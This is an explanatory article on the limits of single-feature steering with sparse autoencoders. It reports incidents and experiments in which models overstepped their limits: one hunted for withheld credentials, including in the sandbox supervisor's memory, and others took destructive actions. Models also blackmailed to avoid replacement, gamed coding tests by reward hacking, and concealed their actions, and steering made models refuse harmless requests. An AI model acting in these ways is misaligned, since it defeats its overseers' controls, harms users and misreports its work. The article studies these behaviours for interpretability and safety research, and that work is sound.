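# Limits of single-feature steering in language models

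## How one feature is found, named and used to steer

Amplifying a feature that researchers have named after something harmful can make a language model behave better. For example, amplifying a feature for unsafe code made one model refuse an unsafe action.

Single-feature steering changes a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. A researcher finds a direction in the model's activations (its internal numbers) that seems to represent one concept, and pushes the activations along that direction or away from it. This direction is called a feature. It has a short label, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms", and researchers often use the label to find it. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its parts. It relies on the linear representation hypothesis,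 the claim that a model's concepts are directions in its activations.

### The residual stream, and why neurons were hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at each token, what comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector as the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer can still affect the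 output.

The individual entries of this vector have no meaning of their own, so reading them one at a time does not show what the vector represents. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model's behaviour would not change.

Some neurons, the individual units inside a layer, respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older vision model, Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually suspect that superposition is the cause. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language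 Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has several unrelated meanings. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens on the other kinds, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings.

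### Training a sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions that span multiple neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to reconstruct the language model's activations using only a few features at a time from a very large set. The researcher runs the language model over a large amount of text, saves the residual stream vectors at one layer, and trains the SAE on them.

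The SAE has two halves. The encoder decides how active each feature is:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Here h is the residual stream vector at one token, and fᵢ(h) is a single number, the activation of feature i. The vector eᵢ is that feature's encoder direction, and eᵢ · h measures how far h points along it. The constant bᵢ acts as a threshold, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so the feature is either off or on to some positive degree.

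The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

ĥ = c + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + f_F(h)d_F

In this equation, ĥ is the rebuilt vector, c is a vector that is the same for every input, F is the number of features, and dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. Steering uses this direction.

Training adjusts all the e's, b's and d's, along with c, to make the following loss small on average:

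‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁(h)‖d₁‖ + f₂(h)‖d₂‖ + … + f_F(h)‖d_F‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its contribution, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the second term, the SAE could spread each vector over thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

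The equations come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), with the letters changed. Their team at Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors captured at least 65% of the variance in the real ones. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. SAEs have since become available to download. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Its SAEs enforce sparsity more directly, by keeping only the 50 or 100 largest feature activations at each token.

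Two facts about this training matter for steering. First, the loss includes no term for the model's later behavior. Bricken and colleagues point this out and consider it an advantage, because the effects on output can then serve as an independent check. Second, a feature's encoder and decoder directions are different vectors. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on his own small model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated directions. His explanation is that the encoder direction has to detect the feature while avoiding interference from similar features, whereas the decoder direction only has to approximate the feature itself.

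### Where a label comes from

The directions in a newly trained SAE are numbered but have no names. There are millions of them, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers use another language model to name them.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical method for labelling features. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they collect 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it was active, mark the tokens that activated it, and show the snippets to an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B), which writes a short description of what the snippets have in common. At their prices, this costs about $200 per million features. Showing the explainer only the snippets with the highest activations gives specific labels that miss much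 of what the feature responds to, while sampling evenly across the activation range can give labels too vague to mean anything.

All of this relies on inputs alone, and no one turns the feature up to see what the model writes. *SAGE* (2025), a later labelling system, likewise defines explaining a feature as describing the input patterns that activate it. Quality checks also focus mostly on inputs. Of the five scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced, four test whether the label helps another model tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Only the fifth, intervention scoring, concerns how changing the feature affects the output. They added it partly because some features are hard to explain from inputs. For example, one feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

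A feature's label is a hypothesis about when the feature fires. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes such interpretations as a priori independent of the feature's influence on behaviour. A label may well match that influence, but nothing in the labelling procedure ensures this.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

To steer, the researcher changes the residual stream at the SAE's layer and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The simplest version, in the notation of *Qwen-Scope*, is

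h' = h + αd

where h is the original vector, d is the feature's decoder direction, α is the size of the push, and h' is what the later layers receive. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. It is convenient to scale d to length 1, so that α is simply the length of the added vector, and to quote the steering strength as a fraction of the average length of h.

Suppose the residual stream vector has length 100 and its component along d (the product d · h) is 10. A steering strength of 0.5 means α = 50, which raises the component along d from 10 to 60. The vector as a whole changes less, growing in length from 100 to about 116 and turning by about 25 degrees. The part of the vector at right angles to d does not change.

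The value of 60 is measured along the decoder direction, but the SAE reads the feature along the encoder direction. If the encoder direction also has length 1 and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the same push raises the SAE's reading by 25, so a feature active at 10 goes to 35. A feature that started well below its threshold, at −30 for example, would rise to −5 and still be off.

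Clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value v, whatever its original value, instead of adding a fixed amount. Templeton and colleagues do this at every token of every input. They split h into the part the SAE reconstructs and the part it misses, change the one feature in the reconstructed part, and add the two parts back together. This adds (v − fᵢ(h))dᵢ to h. If dᵢ has unit length, clamping to 60 adds a vector of length 50 at a token where the feature's activation was already 10, and one of length 60 where the feature was inactive.

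Ablating a feature means clamping its activation to zero. This removes the feature's contribution where it is active and changes nothing where it isn't, so it tests what the feature was doing in that text. Amplification tests what the feature can do when forced on, often in texts where it would have been inactive.

Papers measure steering strength in different units, which causes confusion because a strength of 2 in one paper can't be compared directly with a strength of 2 in another. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest activation they had seen for that feature, so "5×" is five times that maximum and "0" means ablation. Ronge and colleagues define their coefficient so that 0 leaves the model unchanged.

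An older method makes a steering vector without an SAE. It averages the residual stream vectors from texts that show the behaviour, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. Comparing the two groups of texts can also identify an SAE feature to steer with, the one whose activation differs most between them. Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with the older method on seven concepts, building each difference of averages from a handful of examples, often just one or two. The older method steered about as well as the feature for two concepts, but only the feature worked for the other five. However, they had picked the seven concepts because feature steering already succeeded there, and they say the older method might do as well or better with more examples.

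### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

Feature steering became famous through a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found among the 34 million features of their largest SAE. Its strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge. It also fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text. The researchers then clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude normally answers that it has none, but Anthropic reported in May 2024 that the steered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

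That same week the company put the altered model online for about 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a user who asked how to spend $10 was told to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and one who asked for a love story got a tale of a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, saved a recipe from the model in which melting chocolate combines with salty ocean air and the cook pours it over the bridge.

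The company called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, and added that the same techniques could change the strength of features for dangerous code, criminal activity or deception. In one example from the research paper, turning up a scam-email feature made the model write a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write. In another, with an unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum, the model wrote C code with a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw, as the feature's name would suggest. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) raised the concern that bad actors might steer a model to favour a given politician, which assumes that such steering works.

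### From name to effect

The demonstration encouraged people to infer that a feature that fires on texts about X should be named X, and that turning it up will therefore produce more X.

It was reasonable to expect that a feature named from the texts that activate it would push the output in a matching direction. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, every feature they found could be interpreted both as a response to some kind of text and as a push towards some kind of next token. They tested this by giving a language model the labels, written from activating texts alone, and asking it which tokens each feature would promote. It was right 74% of the time, against 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. A one-layer model is the easiest case, though, because there are no further layers between the features and the output. Templeton and colleagues worked with an SAE in the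 middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with half the network between it and the output. They named features from texts in which the features were active, then turned them up in texts where they were inactive, and the resulting behaviour still matched the names.

Anthropic wrote that these matching changes in behaviour validated the features as causes and not mere correlates. That seems right for the features they steered, but there were few of them, and Templeton and colleagues say they selected the bridge feature and its three companions for having straightforward interpretations. They also warn that activating texts "do not establish causal links" to behaviour, so they ran steering experiments to check the labels. People commonly use the labels to predict the effects of steering instead, for millions of features that nobody has checked.

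There are several places where it could break.

- The label may be wrong about the inputs. Ronge and colleagues, working with Llama 3.1, found a feature labelled "references to coffee" that in fact responds to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model stopped writing "coffin" and wrote "casket".
- The label may be right about the inputs and still miss the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. What it promotes is the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".
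- Later layers may do something unexpected with the added vector, and how much they do depends on where it goes in. Steering in early layers tended to produce chaos, Ronge and colleagues report, and in late layers it had little influence.
- The size of the push may take the model somewhere it never goes by itself. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features beyond any value seen in ordinary text to get interesting results, perhaps because related features normally fire together and they were moving only one. At around 100 times the maximum the model typically broke down, for instance repeating one token without end. Too small a push can mislead as well. At a coefficient of 1, a tennis feature in the Llama experiments changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis until the coefficient reached 2.
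- The prompt may decide which effect appears. When Templeton and colleagues pushed a feature for code errors strongly negative on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the bug. When they added ">>>" to the end of the prompt, the marker for a new line of code, the same push made the model rewrite the program correctly.

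## A feature for unsafe code that made a model refuse

The clearest published case of a feature whose effect contradicts its label comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work. Staff had been using early versions internally since February 2026, and on rare occasions one of them took alarming measures to finish a task. In several cases, the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from it. The researchers looked at which SAE features were active during such episodes, then steered with some of them.

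### The search for credentials

In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, a saved code change with a cryptographic signature. The model had no credentials for signing. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!"

The model then inspected the supervisor process (the program in charge of its session), searched the file system for access keys, and read the code that its sandbox used to handle credentials. Finally, it tried to extract the keys directly from the supervisor's memory. It did part of this search through /proc, a Linux directory that exposes the internal state of running programs.

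A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off throughout the session. It peaked when the model suggested using gdb and dd, two low-level tools that can attach to a running program and copy out its memory. Another feature, for security risks and data leaks, became active when the model first looked into /proc and grew stronger during the memory scan. Among the features related to persistence, one fired after each error, and another, which responds to phrases like "jackpot", grew stronger as the model got partway to its goal. Anthropic interprets these activations as a sign that the model had some awareness that its actions were unsafe, but not as clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

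In this transcript, the label accurately described when the feature fires. The feature was active while the model did something risky, and most active at about the riskiest moment. Steering the feature matched only half of what someone who had seen only this transcript would probably predict. Turning it down made the model less reckless, but turning it up did not make the model more reckless.

### Turning the feature up and down

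A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same opening can lead to many different continuations. The researchers used resampling, having the model continue the credential transcript many times while they added the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at one intermediate layer. They repeated this at a range of positive and negative steering strengths.

At each strength, they measured how often the model persisted with the credential search, as judged by another language model, and how often it refused to continue.

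Strongly amplifying the feature sharply reduced the credential search. The model often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to proceed. This is a reversal, a steering result opposite to the one the label suggests. Anthropic reports that the effect appeared at strengths well below those that made the output degraded or incoherent, which is evidence against the explanation that amplification had broken the model.

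Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but without the refusals. The model didn't consider going through /proc and tried to do the task by ordinary means, as one would hope when turning down a feature for unsafe code.

The refusals show that the two pushes worked differently. If the researchers had scored only the search for credentials, the pushes would have looked the same, and one might have concluded that any disturbance disrupts the search. The difference also matters to users, who get an attempt at the task in one case and a refusal in the other.

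In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, as expected from the feature's label. Refusals took over only at higher strengths, and the bad action became rarer again. Because of this non-monotonic effect, a researcher who tried only one strength could have concluded either that the feature promotes misbehaviour or that it prevents it. Anthropic suggests that such features encode both the bad action and a negative connotation that can set off a refusal.

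In the original session, the feature fired on some tokens and not on others. Anthropic describes its general steering procedure as adding the vector uniformly at every token position. If the researchers followed that procedure here, the later layers processed even the user's harmless request about a bug with the "unsafe and risky code" feature forced on. The model might well have treated the whole task as unsafe, where the unsteered model had registered only a few risky steps. The experiment doesn't show whether the model refused because the feature was stronger or because it was active at every token. Testing this would require amplifying the feature only at the tokens where it had already fired.

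The result also contrasts with one from Claude 3 Sonnet, which wrote a buffer overflow when Templeton and colleagues amplified an unsafe-code feature. The two results are compatible because the features come from different models and SAEs, and the situations differ. Claude 3 Sonnet was writing a piece of code, while the other model was partway through a job for a user and could decline to continue. But someone who knew only the two labels could not have told which behaviour to expect.

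### How much one transcript can show

The published graph covers a single transcript. Its confidence bands show the variation between resampled continuations of that transcript, so they measure the result's reliability only for that transcript. Anthropic calls the pattern recurring and the unsafe-code feature a prototypical example of it, but doesn't say how many features or transcripts the researchers tried, or how often the reversal appeared. It briefly describes the settings where the effect was non-monotonic but doesn't show the data from them.

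Anthropic is also unclear about how much the feature must be amplified before the reversal occurs. It calls the amplification strong in the main text but moderate in the graph's caption, and "moderate" also describes the strengths that made bad actions more common in the other settings. Someone repeating the experiment on another model couldn't tell from these descriptions alone how much to amplify the feature.

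This experiment also lacks a random-direction control, which would steer the model with a random vector of the same length to show what any push would do. The same document does include a comparable control for a different experiment, in which the researchers suppressed vectors for the model's awareness of being tested. They built the control vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The credential transcript has no such control, so other strong pushes might also have made the model stop and refuse, whatever their direction.

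Finally, the researchers steered an earlier version of the model. All the most severe incidents came from earlier versions, and the company says the final version misbehaves in these ways much less.

These gaps matter for direct replication, but they matter less for the basic finding. One well-documented case is enough to show that a feature can fire on risky actions and, when amplified, make a coherent model refuse to take them. How common this is remains unknown.

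### Calmer models that did more damage

A companion experiment in the same document tested more transcripts and found another surprising result, with steering vectors that do not come from an SAE. It concerned destructive actions, which are operations that are hard or impossible to reverse and that the user had not properly authorised or had explicitly ruled out. Examples include overwriting another developer's branch, deleting files the user never asked to delete, and changing a live database when the user had asked only for a diagnosis.

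The researchers collected real cases from internal sessions, cut each transcript off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there. The model was far from certain to repeat the action. In a related, similarly built evaluation, both Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, took a destructive action less than half the time, so steering could raise or lower the rate.

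At the cut-off point, the model could act at once or first reason in a thinking block. This reasoning generally made destructive actions less likely, apparently because it drew attention to the risks. The researchers therefore measured how steering changed both how often the model wrote a thinking block and how often it acted destructively.

The researchers tried a large panel of emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features. They made each emotion vector by contrasting the model's activations on stories whose characters feel that emotion, and each persona vector by contrasting activations under prompts that tell the model to take on different personalities. In both cases the researchers chose the name before building the vector, so nobody has to interpret an unnamed direction. The vector may still affect behaviour in ways its name doesn't suggest.

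Anthropic reports three groups of vectors with reliable effects, none of them made up of SAE features:

- Amplifying positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions.
- Amplifying negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.
- Amplifying persona vectors for careful thinking ("perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical") also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.

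The results for the persona vectors are unsurprising. Anthropic calls the emotion results somewhat unexpected and suggests a parallel with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act in a bad mood. On this account, positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think.

These reversals are weaker than the one with the unsafe-code feature, because "relaxed" can mean careless as well as calm, and a paranoid person checks things twice. The result is still evidence against the assumption that a calmer model is safer.

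The evidence is better in that the researchers also studied transcripts without steering, comparing the steps just before a destructive action with the steps just before a harmless thinking block in similar transcripts. Positive emotion vectors were more active before the destructive actions, and negative emotion and careful-thinking vectors were less active. This correlation matches the steering effect, whereas the unsafe-code feature was active during the risky behaviour but suppressed it when strongly amplified.

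However, the company reports the steering results for each group of vectors as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering, which hides the effect of each direction. If a vector reduced destructive actions when steered in either direction, as the unsafe-code feature did with the credential search, this difference could be close to zero and the vector would seem to do nothing. The difference could also come mostly from one direction. The figures support the claim that the two directions have different effects, but they don't show whether each one changes the rate relative to the unsteered model.

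### Blackmail, cheating and anger

The method for building emotion vectors comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which studied another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, had the model write short stories about characters feeling each one, and extracted a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user tells the model they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the researchers raised the dose towards life-threatening levels, changing only the number, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

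The researchers then steered with these vectors in a blackmail test. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does this. Amplifying "desperate" raised the rate, and amplifying "calm" lowered it. Suppressing "calm" produced some extreme responses, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH."

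Moderate amplification of "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model instead exposed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed the leverage that blackmail depends on. A test that counted only blackmail could record this as an improvement, although the model was still doing harm, just less strategically. A rate that falls at high steering strength can mean that the model refused to do something dangerous, as when the unsafe-code feature reduced the credential search, or that it moved to another kind of harm, so someone has to check what the model did instead.

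Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become somewhat less hesitant. This fits the destructive-action results, where amplifying paranoia made the model more careful.

The second test measured reward hacking, in which a model uses a trick to pass a task's tests instead of solving the task. The researchers gave the model coding problems with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One required a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test cases shared, which passed them but wouldn't work in general. Amplifying "desperate" increased reward hacking and amplifying "calm" reduced it. Anthropic mentions no reversal or non-monotonic effect in this test.

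Suppressing "calm" filled the model's reasoning with capital letters and outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Amplifying "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. In those cases, someone reading the output for signs of desperation would have missed the vector's influence.

### Emotion or situation

The two sets of experiments don't support a simple rule about calm. Amplifying "calm" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to blackmail or cheat, but amplifying the closely related "peaceful" and "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models, vectors and behaviours all differ. One plausible explanation is that calm might relieve the pressure that the blackmail and coding tests put on the model, but might also make a model less likely to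 stop and think, which is often how destructive actions happen.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points to a similar tension within the Mythos Preview results. Amplifying negative emotions reduced destructive actions, but the "desperate" vector also rose before reward hacking when the model kept failing at a task. The second finding is a correlation, since the company reports no steering with that vector on those episodes for Mythos Preview. Peiris proposes that emotion vectors may mainly track situations, such as running out of options or having a clear path and the tools to follow it. People describe these situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories will partly track those situations.

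The best support for this is that "paranoia" and "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions. One is an emotional state and the other a personality trait, but both could make the model more likely to treat its situation as one that calls for care. A weaker argument is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cheated while its text stayed composed. Peiris reasons that if desperation were driving the cheating, more of it should have produced visibly desperate text. But adding the vector increased cheating, so the vector is a cause of cheating regardless of how the text sounded. It is still unclear whether "desperate" is the right name for the vector.

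The company reports SAE features but no emotion vectors for two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, and emotion vectors but no SAE features for the episodes of repeated failure. Peiris also suggests applying both tools to both sets of episodes to see whether they pick up the same thing. If the features for concealment were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, watching a model's emotion vectors would miss some of its most worrying behaviour.

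### Effects that changed during training

Even when researchers have tested a feature by steering, the result may not last. Mythos Preview, like other chat models, first learned to predict text and then went through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. To see what post-training had changed, the researchers took transcripts flagged for misaligned actions, cut them off just before the action, and had both the original text predictor and the post-trained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked increased the most, while concealment and destructive actions became modestly less common.

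The researchers then tried to trace these changes to individual features, with little success. Anthropic reports that a feature's effect on the model's behaviour often changed during post-training, which made it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active. There was also no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and how much its activity changed during training.

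Steering with a feature, the usual remedy for an unreliable label, tests the feature's effect in only one version of a model. Further training may change that effect while the label stays the same. It's unclear how serious this problem is, because the company doesn't say how many features changed or by how much. Some of the change may also come from the SAE, which the researchers trained on a single snapshot from post-training. Its decoder directions may fit other snapshots less well.

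In some cases, a much simpler method could explain the new behaviour. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted actions and found examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

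## First view: one feature can feed opposed behaviours

Anthropic's explanation for the refusals is that the "unsafe and risky code" feature represents both the risky action and the idea that the action is bad. A small push makes the idea of the action more prominent, so the model is more likely to act on it. A large push also engages what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit", which competes with the action and eventually overrides it.

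One feature can plausibly feed opposed behaviours because a model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them selectively. Something in its layers must therefore connect recognition to refusal. A feature that researchers named after harmful texts may be part of what the model uses for recognition, and turning it up would then strengthen both the model's representation of harmful acts and its tendency to refuse.

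In one session described in the same system card, a safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. A "policy violation" feature was active when the model first tried to include the flag, and again when it acknowledged that the block was right. During training, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered emptying some files that it had no tool to delete. The model emptied them anyway, so a feature of this kind can be active at its ordinary level without stopping the action. The system card reports no steering with these two features, so this evidence is only correlational.

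### The emotion vectors closest to the feature

Anthropic's evidence for the negative connotation comes from comparing the feature's direction with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors all represented negative, high-arousal (intense) emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

A cosine similarity of 0.13 is a small overlap. The two vectors are about 83 degrees apart, so a push of length 50 along the feature moves the activations by only 6.5 along "hateful".

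The overlap is probably more than chance, though. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives benchmarks for OLMo-3, an open model. If all directions are equally likely, two unrelated ones have a typical cosine similarity of 0.012. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which makes accidental overlaps larger. When random directions follow the same pattern, 95% of similarities are below 0.070. A similarity of 0.13 would be above both benchmarks, if they carry over to Mythos Preview. But they apply to a single comparison, and the highest of many will be larger by chance alone. Anthropic's earlier emotion study had 171 emotions to compare with.

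The ten vectors also aren't independent evidence, because vectors for hatred, disgust and rage presumably point in similar directions, so a feature close to one will be close to the others. Guilt, the emotion in the proposed circuit, is not among the top three. Moderately amplifying "anger" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmail more often, so anger doesn't reliably restrain a model. But amplifying frustration and paranoia made Mythos Preview deliberate more and act destructively less.

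A direct test would split the feature's direction into the part that lies along the negative emotion vectors and the remainder, then steer with each separately. If the negative connotation causes the refusals, steering with the remainder alone shouldn't produce them. Anthropic doesn't report such a test. I think the emotion evidence only weakly supports a dual role, and the case for one rests mostly on what other researchers have found about refusal.

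### A toy model of the competition

A toy model can illustrate how one feature could produce all the steering results. Its numbers don't come from any experiment.

Suppose the model has three options: the bad act (such as searching for credentials), the ordinary route, and refusal. Each option has a score that depends on the steering strength s:

- bad act: 1 + 2s
- ordinary route: 1
- refusal: −3 + 10s

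The feature supports both the bad act and refusal. Refusal starts far behind but gains five times as fast. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

P(bad act) = e^(1 + 2s) / (e^(1 + 2s) + e^1 + e^(−3 + 10s))

| Steering strength s | Bad act | Ordinary route | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
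| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

In the toy model, suppressing the feature makes the bad act less likely, and the ordinary route takes its place without any refusals, as happened in the credential transcript. A small positive push makes the bad act more likely, because refusal is still too unlikely to matter. This matches the rise at moderate strength that Anthropic saw in some other settings. A large positive push makes refusal the most likely outcome, which matches the refusals at high strength.

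It may also explain why the rise appears in some settings and not in others. With these slopes, increasing s slightly makes the bad act more likely only while the ordinary route is more than four times as likely as refusal, which here holds until s reaches about 0.26. If the situation already looks suspicious and refusal starts at a score of 0 instead of −3, the bad act has a probability of 0.42 without steering, and refusal 0.16. Steering in either direction then lowers the probability of the bad act without first raising it. It falls to 0.29 when the feature is amplified to s = 0.2 and to 0.27 when it is suppressed to s = −0.5.

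However, this kind of agreement is easy to get, because adjusting the toy model's two starting scores and two slopes is enough to fit almost any curve with a single peak. The important assumption, that pushing on a harm feature raises refusal steeply, needs separate evidence.

### Harm and refusal as separate directions

Research on this link starts with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a "refusal direction" in the residual stream of many open models. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. The researchers had built it by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could have represented harm, refusal, or both.

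Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful instructions had similar activations whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction made Llama and Qwen models refuse harmless instructions.

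One experiment tested whether the harmfulness direction was just another refusal direction. A question was added to each harmless instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

The "Certainly" result is more informative, because a push towards refusal would not obviously produce an agreeable word. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to have changed the model's assessment. The "No" result is harder to interpret, because "No" is a typical refusal word. When a reader raised this on the post about the work, the researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the "Certainly" result on a Qwen model, flipping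 33% of its replies, but an apparent effect on Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a more careful version of the experiment.

If both findings hold, a harm feature and a refusal feature are distinct, and turning up the harm feature can still lead to refusal, as the dual-role explanation requires.

### From a harm feature to a refusal

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to test whether harm features act before refusal features. They looked for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harm. They treated features common to all seven as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features.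 So the harm features seem to come first and drive the refusal features. The sorting rule is rough, though, because a feature for harm in general would also be common to all seven categories and would count as a refusal feature.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) report the closest parallel to the unsafe-code result in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They wrote three harmless prompts close to what Gemma-2-2b-it would refuse, then amplified SAE features in an early layer. With a "scam" feature amplified, the model responded to a question about how to get a client to pay for a service by saying it would not explain how to scam people. With an "infectious disease" feature amplified, it declined to help with a laboratory experiment on bacteria, citing a potentially dangerous pathogen. A "sexual violence" feature made it refuse to develop a strategy for hugging someone.

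The model seems to have taken the request as one about scamming, though the label "scam" alone might have led a reader to expect it to suggest a scam. Lee, Breck and Arditi added the vector only at the prompt tokens and not while the model was writing, which fits this interpretation. The model's refusals also mentioned the steered concept, while steering along the refusal direction produced more general ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model may start to refuse first and generate a reason afterwards, and a push towards scams would make scams a likely reason. The experiment also used only three prompts, which the researchers wrote for the purpose. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal signal.

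Larger samples exist for steering vectors that don't come from an SAE. In an exploratory project report, Maruyama and Pace steered OLMo 3 7B using differences between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The unsteered model refused about 32% of a mixed set of prompts. Steering towards harmfulness raised refusals sharply, in some cases to almost 100%, while steering away from it lowered them only modestly. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar asymmetry in Llama-3.1-8B by copying activations between matched requests. Adding harmful content strengthened the refusal signal, but removing it had no clear effect. Harm seems to be enough to trigger refusal, but other things seem to help sustain it.

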